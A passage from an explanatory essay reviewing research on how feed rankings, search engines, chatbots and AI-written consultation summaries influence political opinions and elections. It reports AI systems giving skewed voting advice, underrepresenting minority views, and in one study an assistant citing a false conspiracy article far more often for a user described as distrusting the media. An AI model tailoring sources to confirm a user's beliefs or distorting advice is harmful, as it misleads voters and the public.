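An effect of 0.03 is very small, and it may mean that ranking hardly matters. Stray and colleagues give two reasons to think that a platform could have a larger effect. The extension worked only on computers, so it didn't change the feeds on people's phones, and it didn't change what other users posted.

### Posts that people react to but don't value

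Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile tweets. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 users. Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The algorithm also showed people slightly more tweets from their political opponents (16% of political tweets instead of 11%), which counts against the popular idea that ranking isolates users from opposing views.

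Users felt worse about the other party after reading the algorithm's tweets than after reading the chronological ones. They also valued the algorithm's political tweets less. But the researchers asked about each tweet immediately, so they measured a passing reaction. Longer experiments are needed to establish whether such reactions build up into a lasting attitude.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users on 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in their two feeds on the same scale. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in their algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People engage more with what they disagree with, and the algorithm counts an angry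 reply as a sign of interest. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports that this mismatch is worse for Democrats.

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, Democrats were the group whose views barely changed, even though X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. If those posts were mainly the kind that provoke angry replies, there is no reason to expect them to convert anyone. Exposure to a view can make people dislike its supporters without making them more likely to hold it, so measuring what a feed amplifies is a poor way to tell whom it persuades.

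### How null and positive results can both be right

The studies of X found a change in participants' politics, and the studies of Facebook and Instagram did not. These results are compatible, because the experiments differed in what they changed and what they measured. Either set could still be wrong, particularly the X results, which come from smaller samples. It would not be surprising if a replication found a smaller effect.

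The most important difference is between adding an algorithm and removing one. The Meta and X experiments both tested whether removing the algorithm changes people's politics, and both found that it does not. Only the X experiment tested what happens when people start using it. If an algorithm's influence lasts because people keep following the accounts it led them to, a study that switches it off will find no effect, however large the original influence was. This is still a conjecture about Facebook, since no comparable experiment has switched its algorithm on for people who had been without it. Studies in which people leave Facebook offer some indirect support, because leaving also removes the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving reduced polarisation. Another, from 2020, found a drop in support for Trump that fell short of the threshold its researchers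 had set in advance.

The outcomes differ as well. Party loyalty and feelings about the other party are old, stable attitudes, and neither switching X's algorithm on nor switching Meta's off changed them. Switching X's algorithm on did change opinions about matters then in the news, on which many people had presumably not made up their minds. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but by removing nine-tenths of the posts most likely to affect them. Switching to a chronological feed is a less targeted change, and its effects may cancel each other out. For example, Meta's users saw more untrustworthy posts after the switch but spent less time looking at posts overall.

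Finally, "no measurable effect" means that any effect was too small for the study to detect. Most experiments would not detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations, and such a change is harder to detect during a presidential campaign, when people hear about politics from many sources. It could still matter in a very close vote.

Premise 2 looks true of feeds in a modest form. Changing what a feed shows has affected whether some people vote, what they think about particular issues, and how they feel about their political opponents. None of these experiments has shown a feed changing which candidate people vote for. On his blog, the political scientist Kevin Munger observes that presidential vote choice is extremely hard to change, which helps companies that want advertisers to believe their algorithms influence people and politicians to believe they don't.

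### What ranking does to people who post

All the ranking experiments described so far have the same limitation, which Clementson explained in November 2026. They compare two selections from the same supply of posts, but ranking has already changed that supply. If years of ranking have made posts angrier everywhere, an experiment would find little difference between the feeds or in people's attitudes, even though the whole conversation had become worse. He therefore thinks that mixed findings about short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the information everyone shares. Munger had made a similar argument about the Meta studies, suggesting that audiences' response to the people who produce content is by far the largest effect of social media.

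This is a good argument about what the experiments can't measure, but it is not evidence that the unmeasured effect is large. If someone used it to dismiss every null result, no experiment on individuals could contradict it. Testing it requires experiments in which users influence what later users see.

One such test is D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They built a small news site where volunteers saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one and could then "highlight" it, as one might like or share a post. Each click raised the article's popularity for the people who came later:

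popularity gained = 1 for a click, or 1 + η if the reader also highlights the article

The site's designer chooses η, the extra weight the ranking gives to active engagement. In the simulations, η went up to 100, so one highlighted click counted as much as 101 plain ones. The experiment confirmed that people with extreme views highlight more than moderates do, which gives them extra influence over the ranking.

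Suppose 10 of every 100 readers hold extreme views and highlight 20% of the articles they click, while the other 90 highlight 1%. With η at 100, each click by an extreme reader adds 21 points on average, and each click by a moderate adds 2. If every reader clicks once, the 10 extreme readers contribute 210 points and the 90 moderates 180, so a tenth of the readers contribute more to the ranking than everyone else combined. With η at zero, the extreme readers would contribute a tenth of the points.

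The articles that extreme readers prefer therefore rise, and moderates click on them more often because they are near the top. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that a ranking with a large reward for highlighting, and separate lists for left, centre and right, made their volunteers' reading more extreme and more polarised than a neutral ranking did. They measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe. They also used a fixed supply of articles, so the experiment shows how readers affect one another through the ranking but leaves out the writers, who are central to Clementson's argument.

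To measure how ranking affects the people who write posts, an experiment would have to change the ranking for a whole community, such as every user in a few dozen towns, leave it unchanged in other towns, and run long enough for people to adapt how they post. Browser extensions cannot do this because they reach only the volunteers who install them, but a platform could. Facebook's voting experiments suggest the effort would be worthwhile. Unusually, they measured the effects on friends of the people who saw the message, and most of the extra votes they estimated came from those friends.

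## What tests of search engines and AI assistants have found

Facebook could use public records to check whether its voting reminders worked, because it ran the feed and knew who its users were. Researchers who study search engines and AI assistants have rarely had that access, so they tend to study either how results affect people or what real systems show, but not both. Some show people rigged results on an imitation search engine and measure how their opinions change. Others send questions to Google, ChatGPT and other real systems and record the answers.

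### Thirty search results in a different order

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleagues built an imitation search engine called Kadoodle to test whether the order of search results can change how people vote. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) describes five experiments in which undecided voters in the United States and India used it. Epstein (2023) later included the whole paper in his testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

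In each of the first three experiments, 102 people from the San Diego area read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals for prime minister of Australia in 2010, and said which of them they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle before voting again. Everyone could view the same 30 real search results, six to a screen. Independent raters had scored how strongly each linked page favoured either candidate, and the researchers used these scores to order the results. For one group, the results ran from the most pro-Gillard to the most pro-Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate.

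Kadoodle removed nothing, so a determined reader could have found every page. But participants spent most of their time on the first screen.

The fourth experiment repeated the procedure online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 parliamentary election. The researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted and gave each a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. This experiment had no neutral group.

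The bias was easy to hide. In the first San Diego experiment, a quarter of the people who saw biased rankings showed some awareness of the bias. When the researchers disguised it by moving one page favouring the other candidate up to third place, nobody did. Among the Americans online, who saw the same disguised ranking, about 9% noticed the bias, and those who noticed moved towards the favoured candidate at least as much as everyone else. These figures probably understate how many people noticed. To avoid planting the idea, Epstein and Robertson asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, and somebody can notice a slant without being bothered by it.

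### What a shift of 20% means

The paper's best-known finding is that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Most readers will take this to mean that one undecided voter in five changes sides. Epstein and Robertson calculated something else, which they call vote manipulation power:

VMP = (x′ − x) ÷ x

Here x is the number of people who, before searching, supported the candidate their ranking favoured, and x′ is the number who supported that candidate afterwards. The formula divides the gain by x, not by the number of people who saw the ranking. If two candidates start with equal support, VMP is therefore twice the net share of people who moved, and with three equally supported candidates it is three times that share. Readers can easily calculate both VMP and the net share from the head counts in the paper.

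| Experiment | People who saw a biased ranking | Supported the favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Net gain as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego, heavier disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19% |
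| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The last column is the one to compare with s, the net share of people reached who change their vote. The figure is still large for the Americans, at nearly one in five, but it is less than one in 25 for the Indian voters, the only participants who faced a real choice.

India's VMP of 10.6% is also well short of 20%. Epstein and Robertson raise it to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who gave what they call oppositional responses. The totals fit exactly if these people supported the favoured candidate before searching and abandoned him afterwards. Without them, his support rises from 672 to 805, an increase of 19.8%. On this reading, 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away, and the higher figure leaves out everyone who moved away.

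The researchers defend this by arguing that a company with detailed profiles of its users would not send a biased ranking to people likely to react against it. A company could reasonably want to avoid those people, but it would have to identify them in advance. Some of the 56 may also have simply changed their minds after reading about the politicians, rather than reacting against the ranking. The researchers also expected better rankings to have a larger effect, and partway through the election they adjusted theirs on the advice of a local consultant. VMP was 9.5% before the adjustment and 12.3% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

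To estimate what such an effect could do to a two-candidate race, Epstein and Robertson multiply three quantities:

largest margin that rankings can overturn = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × VMP

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%, biased search rankings could decide an election with a margin of up to 2% (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25). With the VMP of 10.6% measured in India, the limit is 0.85%, which is still larger than the 0.24% margin in the actual election between Gillard and Abbott.

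### Objections to the experiments

Participants in the American experiments knew almost nothing about Gillard or Abbott. Epstein and Robertson chose an Australian election because they wanted people who were truly undecided. The obvious objection is that people who have never heard of two politicians should be influenced by what they read about them, since they have nothing to check it against. In the online experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The researchers addressed the objection with the Indian experiment, in which participants rated their familiarity with the three politicians at about 8 out of 10. The effect was smaller but still present.

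A second weakness is that people voted again as soon as they finished searching, after less than five minutes on average in India. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be short-lived, but reply that a real search engine could show people biased rankings for weeks. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), a later paper from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger and larger shifts. An effect that fades between searches might therefore still build up over a campaign, although its influence on the election would depend on how much of it is left on polling day.

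The experiments also left out sources that would normally counter a biased ranking. Participants could read only what Kadoodle offered before they voted again, while real voters see advertisements, talk to their families and watch the news. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), from Epstein's group, tested exposure to bias on more than one platform, but the platforms all leaned the same way. Epstein and Robertson reply that one company controls search in most countries, so a candidate can't answer a biased ranking with a ranking of her own. That is true, but she can answer it on television or by campaigning door to door.

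A study of television gives some idea of how much influence remains despite this competition. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) estimated that when the conservative channel Fox News entered new local markets in the United States, it moved between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. Epstein and Robertson call this small compared with their own effect, but they are comparing real votes with the stated preferences of undecided people. If the Indian VMP is put into their formula with the same assumptions as before, biased rankings would switch about 0.4% of all votes, similar to the Fox News estimate.

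Later experiments leave little doubt that the basic effect exists on an imitation search engine. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans on Kadoodle, each on a topic they had no strong views about. The number of people holding the opinion that the results favoured rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking, and 17.8% for whether people are born gay or choose to be. The rise for artificial intelligence was from 124 to 155 of 246 people, a net shift of 13% of the group. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) found a VMP of 44.1% with ordinary results and 48.7% when a box above them gave a direct answer. That difference could be chance, but people who saw the box opened about a fifth fewer results. Independent replications would be more convincing than these experiments, but at least eight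 of the fifteen works that Epstein and Li cite as full or partial replications come from Epstein's own group.

None of this is evidence that a company has rigged its results. Epstein nevertheless wrote in ProMarket that Google has probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections for years. The 2015 paper contains a similar number, but it is the share of national elections won by margins under 3% (nearly a quarter), many of which rankings could affect. For Epstein's claim to follow, Google's rankings would have to have favoured the eventual winner in nearly all of those elections, by enough to decide the result, with nothing to offset them. After Donald Trump accused Google of rigging results against him, the company said in a statement published by Talking Points Memo that it never ranks results to manipulate political sentiment.

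Epstein and Robertson point out that some candidate's pages will come first even if nobody rigs the ranking. Whether this has helped any candidate depends partly on what real search engines put at the top.

### What search engines showed before two elections

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied search results and AI answers before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They ran automated browsers that clicked, scrolled and typed like people in five European countries and 15 American counties. The browsers entered neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers collected about 4,360 first pages of results and 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and counted the parties, politicians and issues that came up.

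In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, except for Google in Germany and Austria. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo mentioned it more often than all the other families combined.

Damião and colleagues compared these counts with several baselines: equal attention for every family, the previous election's results, current polls, and coverage in popular news outlets. The far right got more mentions than expected from any of them. This rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the search engines were only reflecting news coverage.

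In the United States, the two parties came up about equally often, with a small tilt towards the Republicans. The tilt was larger in the issues Google returned. When the browsers searched Google for the most important issues in the 2024 election, 83% of the results that mentioned a classifiable issue mentioned one that mattered more to Republican voters. Much of this is due to the economy, which was important to nearly everybody. Without it, the share drops to 62%, which still gives no sign that Google's choice of topics was unfair to Trump. The other three search engines were fairly balanced.

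The main limitation is that Damião and colleagues counted names in headlines and web addresses without separating hostile mentions from favorable ones. A story about a far-right party's expenses scandal counts the same as an admiring profile. Attention may help a party even when the coverage is bad, but a count of names can't show whether it does. Many results also named no party or politician. The share that named at least one ranged from 7% for Bing in Europe to 59% for Google in the United States.

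### AI answers above the links

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) measured how often Google puts an AI-written summary above its results. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results for 243 countries. Because the queries did not change, any rise in AI answers had to come from Google, not from people asking different questions.

AI answers appeared in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that received an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. Iceland, where nearly everybody is online, got them for only 7% of queries.

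Google answered 1% of Covid queries with AI in 2024 and over 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues attribute the increase to American politics. The Biden administration had pressed platforms to limit Covid misinformation, and Trump signed an order condemning that policy on the first day of his second term. They write that exposure to AI answers then jumped "almost overnight".

This explanation is an inference that their data can't confirm. Two snapshots a year apart show a change, but not exactly when or why it happened. Over that year, AI answers were spreading to every topic and Covid was becoming less urgent. Still, the figures suggest that Google had a special rule. In 2024, AI answered 51% of other health queries in the seven countries but almost no Covid queries, which is hard to explain unless somebody had decided to hold Covid back. By 2025, the results for Covid were much like those for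 any other health topic. Google probably lifted a restriction, but the reason could have been political pressure, more confidence in the software or something else that only the company knows.

Whatever the reason, people who searched for the same words a year apart got a different kind of answer, with no notice that the policy had changed. The Covid answers were also harder to check, because only half of them showed sources, compared with 92% of AI answers on other subjects.

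Google also quietly stopped putting a warning banner on searches that returned mostly low-quality pages. Researchers found the banners missing in September 2024, weeks before early voting began in the US election, according to Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids*. Many of the searches that used to trigger a banner still returned low-quality sites.

Aral and colleagues also compared the sources behind AI answers with those in ordinary search results. The AI answers linked more to the thousand most visited websites and less to smaller ones. They cited fewer sources with high credibility ratings and more with low ones. They also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. The text of the answers was less varied in every category of query. This loss of variety may matter more for collective decisions than the change in political lean, since a majority is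 less reliable when voters share their sources.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Giving good voting advice is hard in the Netherlands, where voters choose among many parties with overlapping programmes. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested which parties chatbots would recommend. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority created 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French assistant Le Chat, and asked for voting advice. Firstpost reported that the authority based the profiles on established Dutch voting aids. These are websites, such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, that ask people about policies and compare their answers with the parties' positions.

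Chatbots tested as voting aids recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. The PVV got about 30% of first recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

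The test used the same number of profiles for each of the 15 parties then in the Dutch parliament, so a perfect adviser would have named these two parties first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots did so more than four times as often. They almost never put the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats or two smaller parties first, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly.

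This result is clearer than most audits can offer because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of political balance. It also shows a bias that someone measuring only the average left-right lean of the advice might have missed, since the two favourites are on opposite sides and got similar shares. The bad advice went to voters in the centre and those whose views matched a smaller party.

The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model probably picks whichever party seems a safe choice for someone on that side of politics, and can't always tell similar parties apart. The two parties the chatbots recommended most were also projected to win the most seats in polls, so a model's training data would have included a lot about them. But fame doesn't fully explain the results, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing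 party with less press coverage, surprisingly often.

The test doesn't show what ordinary users would have seen, because few people give a chatbot a complete profile of their political views. Someone who asks what the parties think about housing may get a good answer.

### What an assistant remembers about the user

The Dutch profiles gave the chatbots information about each voter's beliefs. An assistant with a memory may already have such information, and Hagar measured how much it changes which sources the assistant chooses.

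Hagar put five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections to six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar varied only a note of one or two sentences about the user, and gave the models no instruction to act on it. He ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 trials in all, and compared the sources the models cited with those they cited when there was no note.

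He scored the political balance of the first three sources by subtracting the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the total number of sources. The score ranges from −1, when all three lean left, to 1, when all three lean right.

| Note about the user | Average change across the six models |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a particular publisher | That publisher is among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
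| Is a Republican | Balance moves right by 0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | Balance moves left by 0.035, which could be chance |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and has a theory about the integrity of the election | Balance moves right by 0.123, and about 6 more answers per 100 cite the false article |
| Is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No clear change |
| Keeps a houseplant on the desk | No detectable change |

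A shift of 0.125 is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. This modest shift moved the sources closer to the middle, because without any note all six models leaned left. Naming a publisher had a much larger effect, but a reader who likes a newspaper may be pleased to see more of it.

The note about distrust is the most worrying, because it made some models more likely to offer false material to the person most inclined to believe it. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 24% of its answers without the note and 54% with it. The three OpenAI models never cited it. Hagar recorded which articles the models cited but not what they wrote about them, so some answers may have brought up a conspiracy theory to rebut it.

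He also wrote the notes himself and used open software instead of a commercial product, so the size of these effects in normal use of ChatGPT or Claude is unknown. The effects still point to a gap in other audits, because a researcher who questions an assistant from a new account sees only the answers it gives when it has no information about the user.

### What people do with the answers

Almost everything known about real search engines and assistants concerns their output. Evidence about how people respond is much thinner, and most of it is about reading habits and trust, not politics. Aral and colleagues collect some of it. In a Pew analysis from July 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it did not. Searches that trigger a summary may need fewer clicks anyway, so the summary may not have caused the whole difference.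 In randomised experiments, people who searched with a language model finished in half the time taken by users of ordinary search. They were about as accurate when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Adding links to an AI answer made people trust it more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

For AI voting advice, there are only surveys of what people intend to do. In a University of Amsterdam survey (2025), about one in ten Dutch respondents said they were likely to ask AI how to vote. The share was 17% among people aged 18 to 34 and 6% among those aged 55 and over. Actual use of AI for news was lower, at 5% of the Dutch population and 11% of those aged 18 to 34, according to figures cited in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

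None of these studies followed anyone from a real search result or chatbot recommendation to a vote. The Indian experiment comes closest, since its participants were about to vote in a real election, but they used an imitation search engine and nobody checked how they voted. The experiments on chatbot persuasion measured opinions, and the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade. An assistant that recommends the wrong party because it can't tell two programmes apart is a different case, and its users may well ignore its advice.

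The Dutch election result is also weak evidence of whether chatbots changed votes. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats, and the winner was D66, a centrist party that the chatbots seldom put first. Any influence the chatbots had was clearly weaker than the other forces in that campaign, but the two parties might have lost slightly more without it. Dutch seats are roughly proportional to votes, so each of the 150 seats represents about 0.67% of the vote. If one voter in ten asked a chatbot, about 7% of them would have to switch to the same party on its advice to move a single seat. Nobody knows whether the real figure is closer to 7% or to zero.

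## Cases at the scale of a city, a nation and a continent

A seat in the Dutch parliament represents roughly 70,000 votes. In a town where 4,000 people vote, the same share of the total is 27 people. A campaigner who knocks on doors would find it much harder to persuade 70,000 people than 27. But the owner of a filter that already reaches everybody can apply one rule to all of them, and so spends almost nothing extra to influence a bigger electorate. Size matters more to outsiders, who have to pay for accounts, influencers or messages by the thousand.

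| | City | Nation | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People one filter can reach | Thousands to millions | Millions | Hundreds of millions |
| Other sources of news | Often one or two newsrooms | Several national outlets | Many, divided by language |
| Typical decisions | Local votes, consultations, council meetings | Elections and referendums | Mostly separate national votes, and shared habits such as where people shop |
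| Who can check the filter | Residents and officials, if they have time | Universities, journalists and courts | The company itself, and regulators with legal powers |

Low turnout makes small places easier to sway. Suppose 4,000 of a town's 10,000 eligible voters vote, and one side leads by 51% to 49%. A selective reminder of the kind Zittrain imagined could overturn that 80-vote lead by bringing out 81 of the 6,000 people who would have stayed at home, or 1.4%. If 8,000 people voted and split the same way, the reminder would have to bring out 161 of the remaining 2,000, or 8%.

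Even fewer people take part in council meetings. In California, a meeting has about 30 speakers on average, nearly half of them members of the public, according to *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026). A neighbourhood feed that brought a dozen more residents to speak at one meeting would almost double the number of speakers from the public.

In a town with one newspaper or none, news that a feed withholds has few other ways to reach people. But residents can still walk past the building site or ask a neighbour who was at the meeting. Nobody can check what a feed leaves out across a whole continent this way. People there see different selections in dozens of languages, and a baseline that makes sense in one country may not in the next.

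### Summaries of what residents said

English councils must consult the public before they adopt a local plan, which sets out where new homes and businesses can go. Councillors learn about the responses largely from a report that council officers write. An AI system that drafts this report determines what the council hears from residents, rather than what residents see.

The planning service for Cambridge and the surrounding district tested such a tool, PlanAI, on three consultations in January 2025. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that planners took over 60 hours to log and summarise 320 submissions, including more than 18 hours writing the summaries. PlanAI wrote its own summaries and an overview report in 16 minutes. Other councils have used general-purpose tools. *'Mammoth task' becomes manageable* reports that East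 Devon ran more than 3,500 responses through Microsoft's Copilot. A manager in Nelson, New Zealand, says in RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* that AI counted views for and against and gave staff a starting point for their report to the council.

The Cambridge team found no noticeable difference in quality between PlanAI's summaries of single submissions and the planners'. The team could not make the same comparison for PlanAI's overview, where a minority view could most easily disappear, because the planners had not written one.

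Problems with overviews did appear when five more planning authorities tried the tool. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the British ministry responsible for planning, says that some early reports did not distinguish between issues raised by many people and issues raised by few. Staff in Greenwich also found comments filed under the wrong policies. The ministry describes the tool's output as impartial, with no weighting of views, but a summary can hardly avoid weighting them. If 500 people object to traffic and five to flood risk, giving each objection one sentence plays down traffic, while giving them space in proportion to numbers may squeeze out flood risk. It isn't obvious which is fairer, because a consultation isn't a vote, and one resident who knows where it floods may be more use to planners than 500 copies of a form letter.

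*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well summaries by 18 language models represent minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. Each model summarised both sets, and a separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each opinion was represented on a scale from 0 to 1. With every model, the opinions of people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower than everyone else's. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software flagged as unusual also scored lower with most models, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by at most 0.002, so small group size alone doesn't explain the gap.

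For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models were only 0.07 apart. But a lower score does not mean a summary left an opinion out altogether, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). Also, some of the people who felt outnumbered held quite common opinions and expressed them hesitantly.

Some newer tools let readers trace a summary back to its sources. VoicesView, which *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes, links each statement in its summaries of council comments to the comment that supports it. *Traceable by Design* (2026) does something similar for an EU consultation on online consumer protection, attaching 20,951 verbatim quotations to its analysis of 4,322 responses. These links help a councillor check that a statement has a basis, but they don't help her find comments that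 the summary left out.

To find what an AI summary has left out, somebody has to read every response. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* promises that planners will continue to do so. East Devon's responses came to 1.1 million words, which one officer reading 250 words a minute would need about 73 hours to finish. That is tedious but possible, and officers will be more tempted to skip it as the summaries improve. According to Digital Planning Directory, AI-analysed reports have already formed part of the evidence for Winchester's local plan, which passed its formal examination. There is no documented case of a council deciding differently because of what an AI summary left out, but such a case would be hard to notice.

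### A false discount in London

People in a city can also produce a collective result without deciding anything together, for example by all using electricity at once. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who sends Londoners a fake offer of half-price electricity from 8 to 10 pm, when demand peaks.

The researchers first asked 5,124 people online how likely they would be to change their electricity use after receiving such a message, and how likely they would be to forward it to friends. They then simulated its spread through artificial networks of a million people, 200,000 of whom heard directly from the attacker. With six hours' notice and an hour for each round of forwarding, between 11% and 30% of people moved their electricity use into the peak. The researchers applied those figures to a model of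 London's grid. With electric-car ownership at 20%, the blackout hit 7.3% of residents at the lower figure and all of them at the higher one. Because overloaded lines trip, a moderate increase in participation can turn a local blackout into a citywide one.

The survey is the weakest part of the study. Raman and colleagues treated an answer of 5 out of 10 as a 50% chance that the person would act, but people often don't do what they say they will. They also had to infer the grid's layout from road maps because the real layout is not public. In their model, a grid that engineers had reinforced five years ahead of demand still supplied power to more than 80% of residents even if everyone fell for the message.

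In this attack, the attacker sends people a lie directly instead of influencing what a filter selects, so it isn't an example of the claim. But the blackout happens because people act at the same time, and a true message could cause that too. If an assistant gave a million households the same sensible advice about when to charge their cars, each could be right to follow it and still contribute to an overload, since none could see how many others had received it. Raman and colleagues did not test this, and a grid operator who saw the demand coming could respond.

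### Canada and Australia without news on Facebook

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires the largest platforms to pay news organisations for carrying their work. Meta responded by withholding news from Facebook and Instagram users across Canada, starting on 1 August 2023. The company had announced this in advance.

A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, reported that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms and 43% across all social media. About 30% of local outlets were no longer active on social media. Although Meta had not kept the ban secret, only 22% of Canadians knew about it. The ban was still in force during the federal election of April 2025.

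Engagement counts likes, comments and shares, so its collapse doesn't show how much less Canadians know. People who miss a national story on Facebook will probably come across it elsewhere, but they have fewer other places to find a story about a town council. The loss of local outlets therefore matters more than the average suggests, though these figures can't show how it affected any local decision.

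Facebook had already tried the same tactic in Australia in February 2021, while parliament was considering a similar law. It blocked news for about a week. It also blocked the pages of health departments and emergency services, which it called a mistake. Facebook restored the news after the government agreed to amend the bill. A company that controlled what people saw had helped to change a national law within days, but through open bargaining. The tactic could not have worked in secret, because the government had to know who was withholding the news and what would bring it back.

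### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a hard-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. According to intelligence reports that the president had just declassified, about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become active shortly before the vote, and one user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. The reports suggested that a state had sponsored the campaign, but they did not include proof.

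The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax officials had found that money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, funded one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu. In September 2025, prosecutors blamed Russia for a broad influence campaign and charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, which he denies. Neither finding shows how TikTok ranked his videos, or how many of his views came from paid promotion rather than from people who simply liked the videos.

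Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes and the third-placed candidate 1.77 million. To put him in the run-off, TikTok would have had to win him about 350,000 votes, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates. That is one in six of his votes and nearly 4% of all those cast. No experiment on a real feed has shown an effect on votes that large, but none has involved a candidate most voters had barely heard of, and biased rankings on Epstein's imitation search engine had their largest effect on people who knew little about the candidates.

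The repeat election in May 2025 is some evidence that many voters already wanted a candidate like Georgescu. George Simion, a nationalist who courted Georgescu's voters, took 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. But the annulment may have won Simion some sympathy, so his result is not a reliable estimate of the vote Georgescu would have received without TikTok.

### TikTok in Saxony-Anhalt

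The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) was the clear winner of the election in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026, though it fell short of an absolute majority, as n-tv's *NGO stellt massive Desinformation vor Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt fest* (2026) reports. Its lead candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, had almost half as many TikTok followers as the state has eligible voters, according to NPR's *Germany's far-right poised for power in state election* (2026). (Followers can live anywhere, so this does not mean that half the electorate followed him.)

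The campaign group Global Witness tested what TikTok recommended before the vote. It created eight accounts, one for each combination of two ages, two sexes and left or right interests. It trained each account by lingering on selected videos and then searching for the name of the state. For the last two weeks of the campaign, each account automatically viewed 25 recommended posts a day, pausing for 30 seconds on any that an AI model identified as political. TikTok showed seven of the eight accounts more right-wing than left-wing posts.

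Wannenmacher (2026), in *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, confirmed that count but found that the headline overstated the data. Global Witness wrote of "far-right content", but its "right" category also included posts from the centre-right CDU and the liberal FDP.

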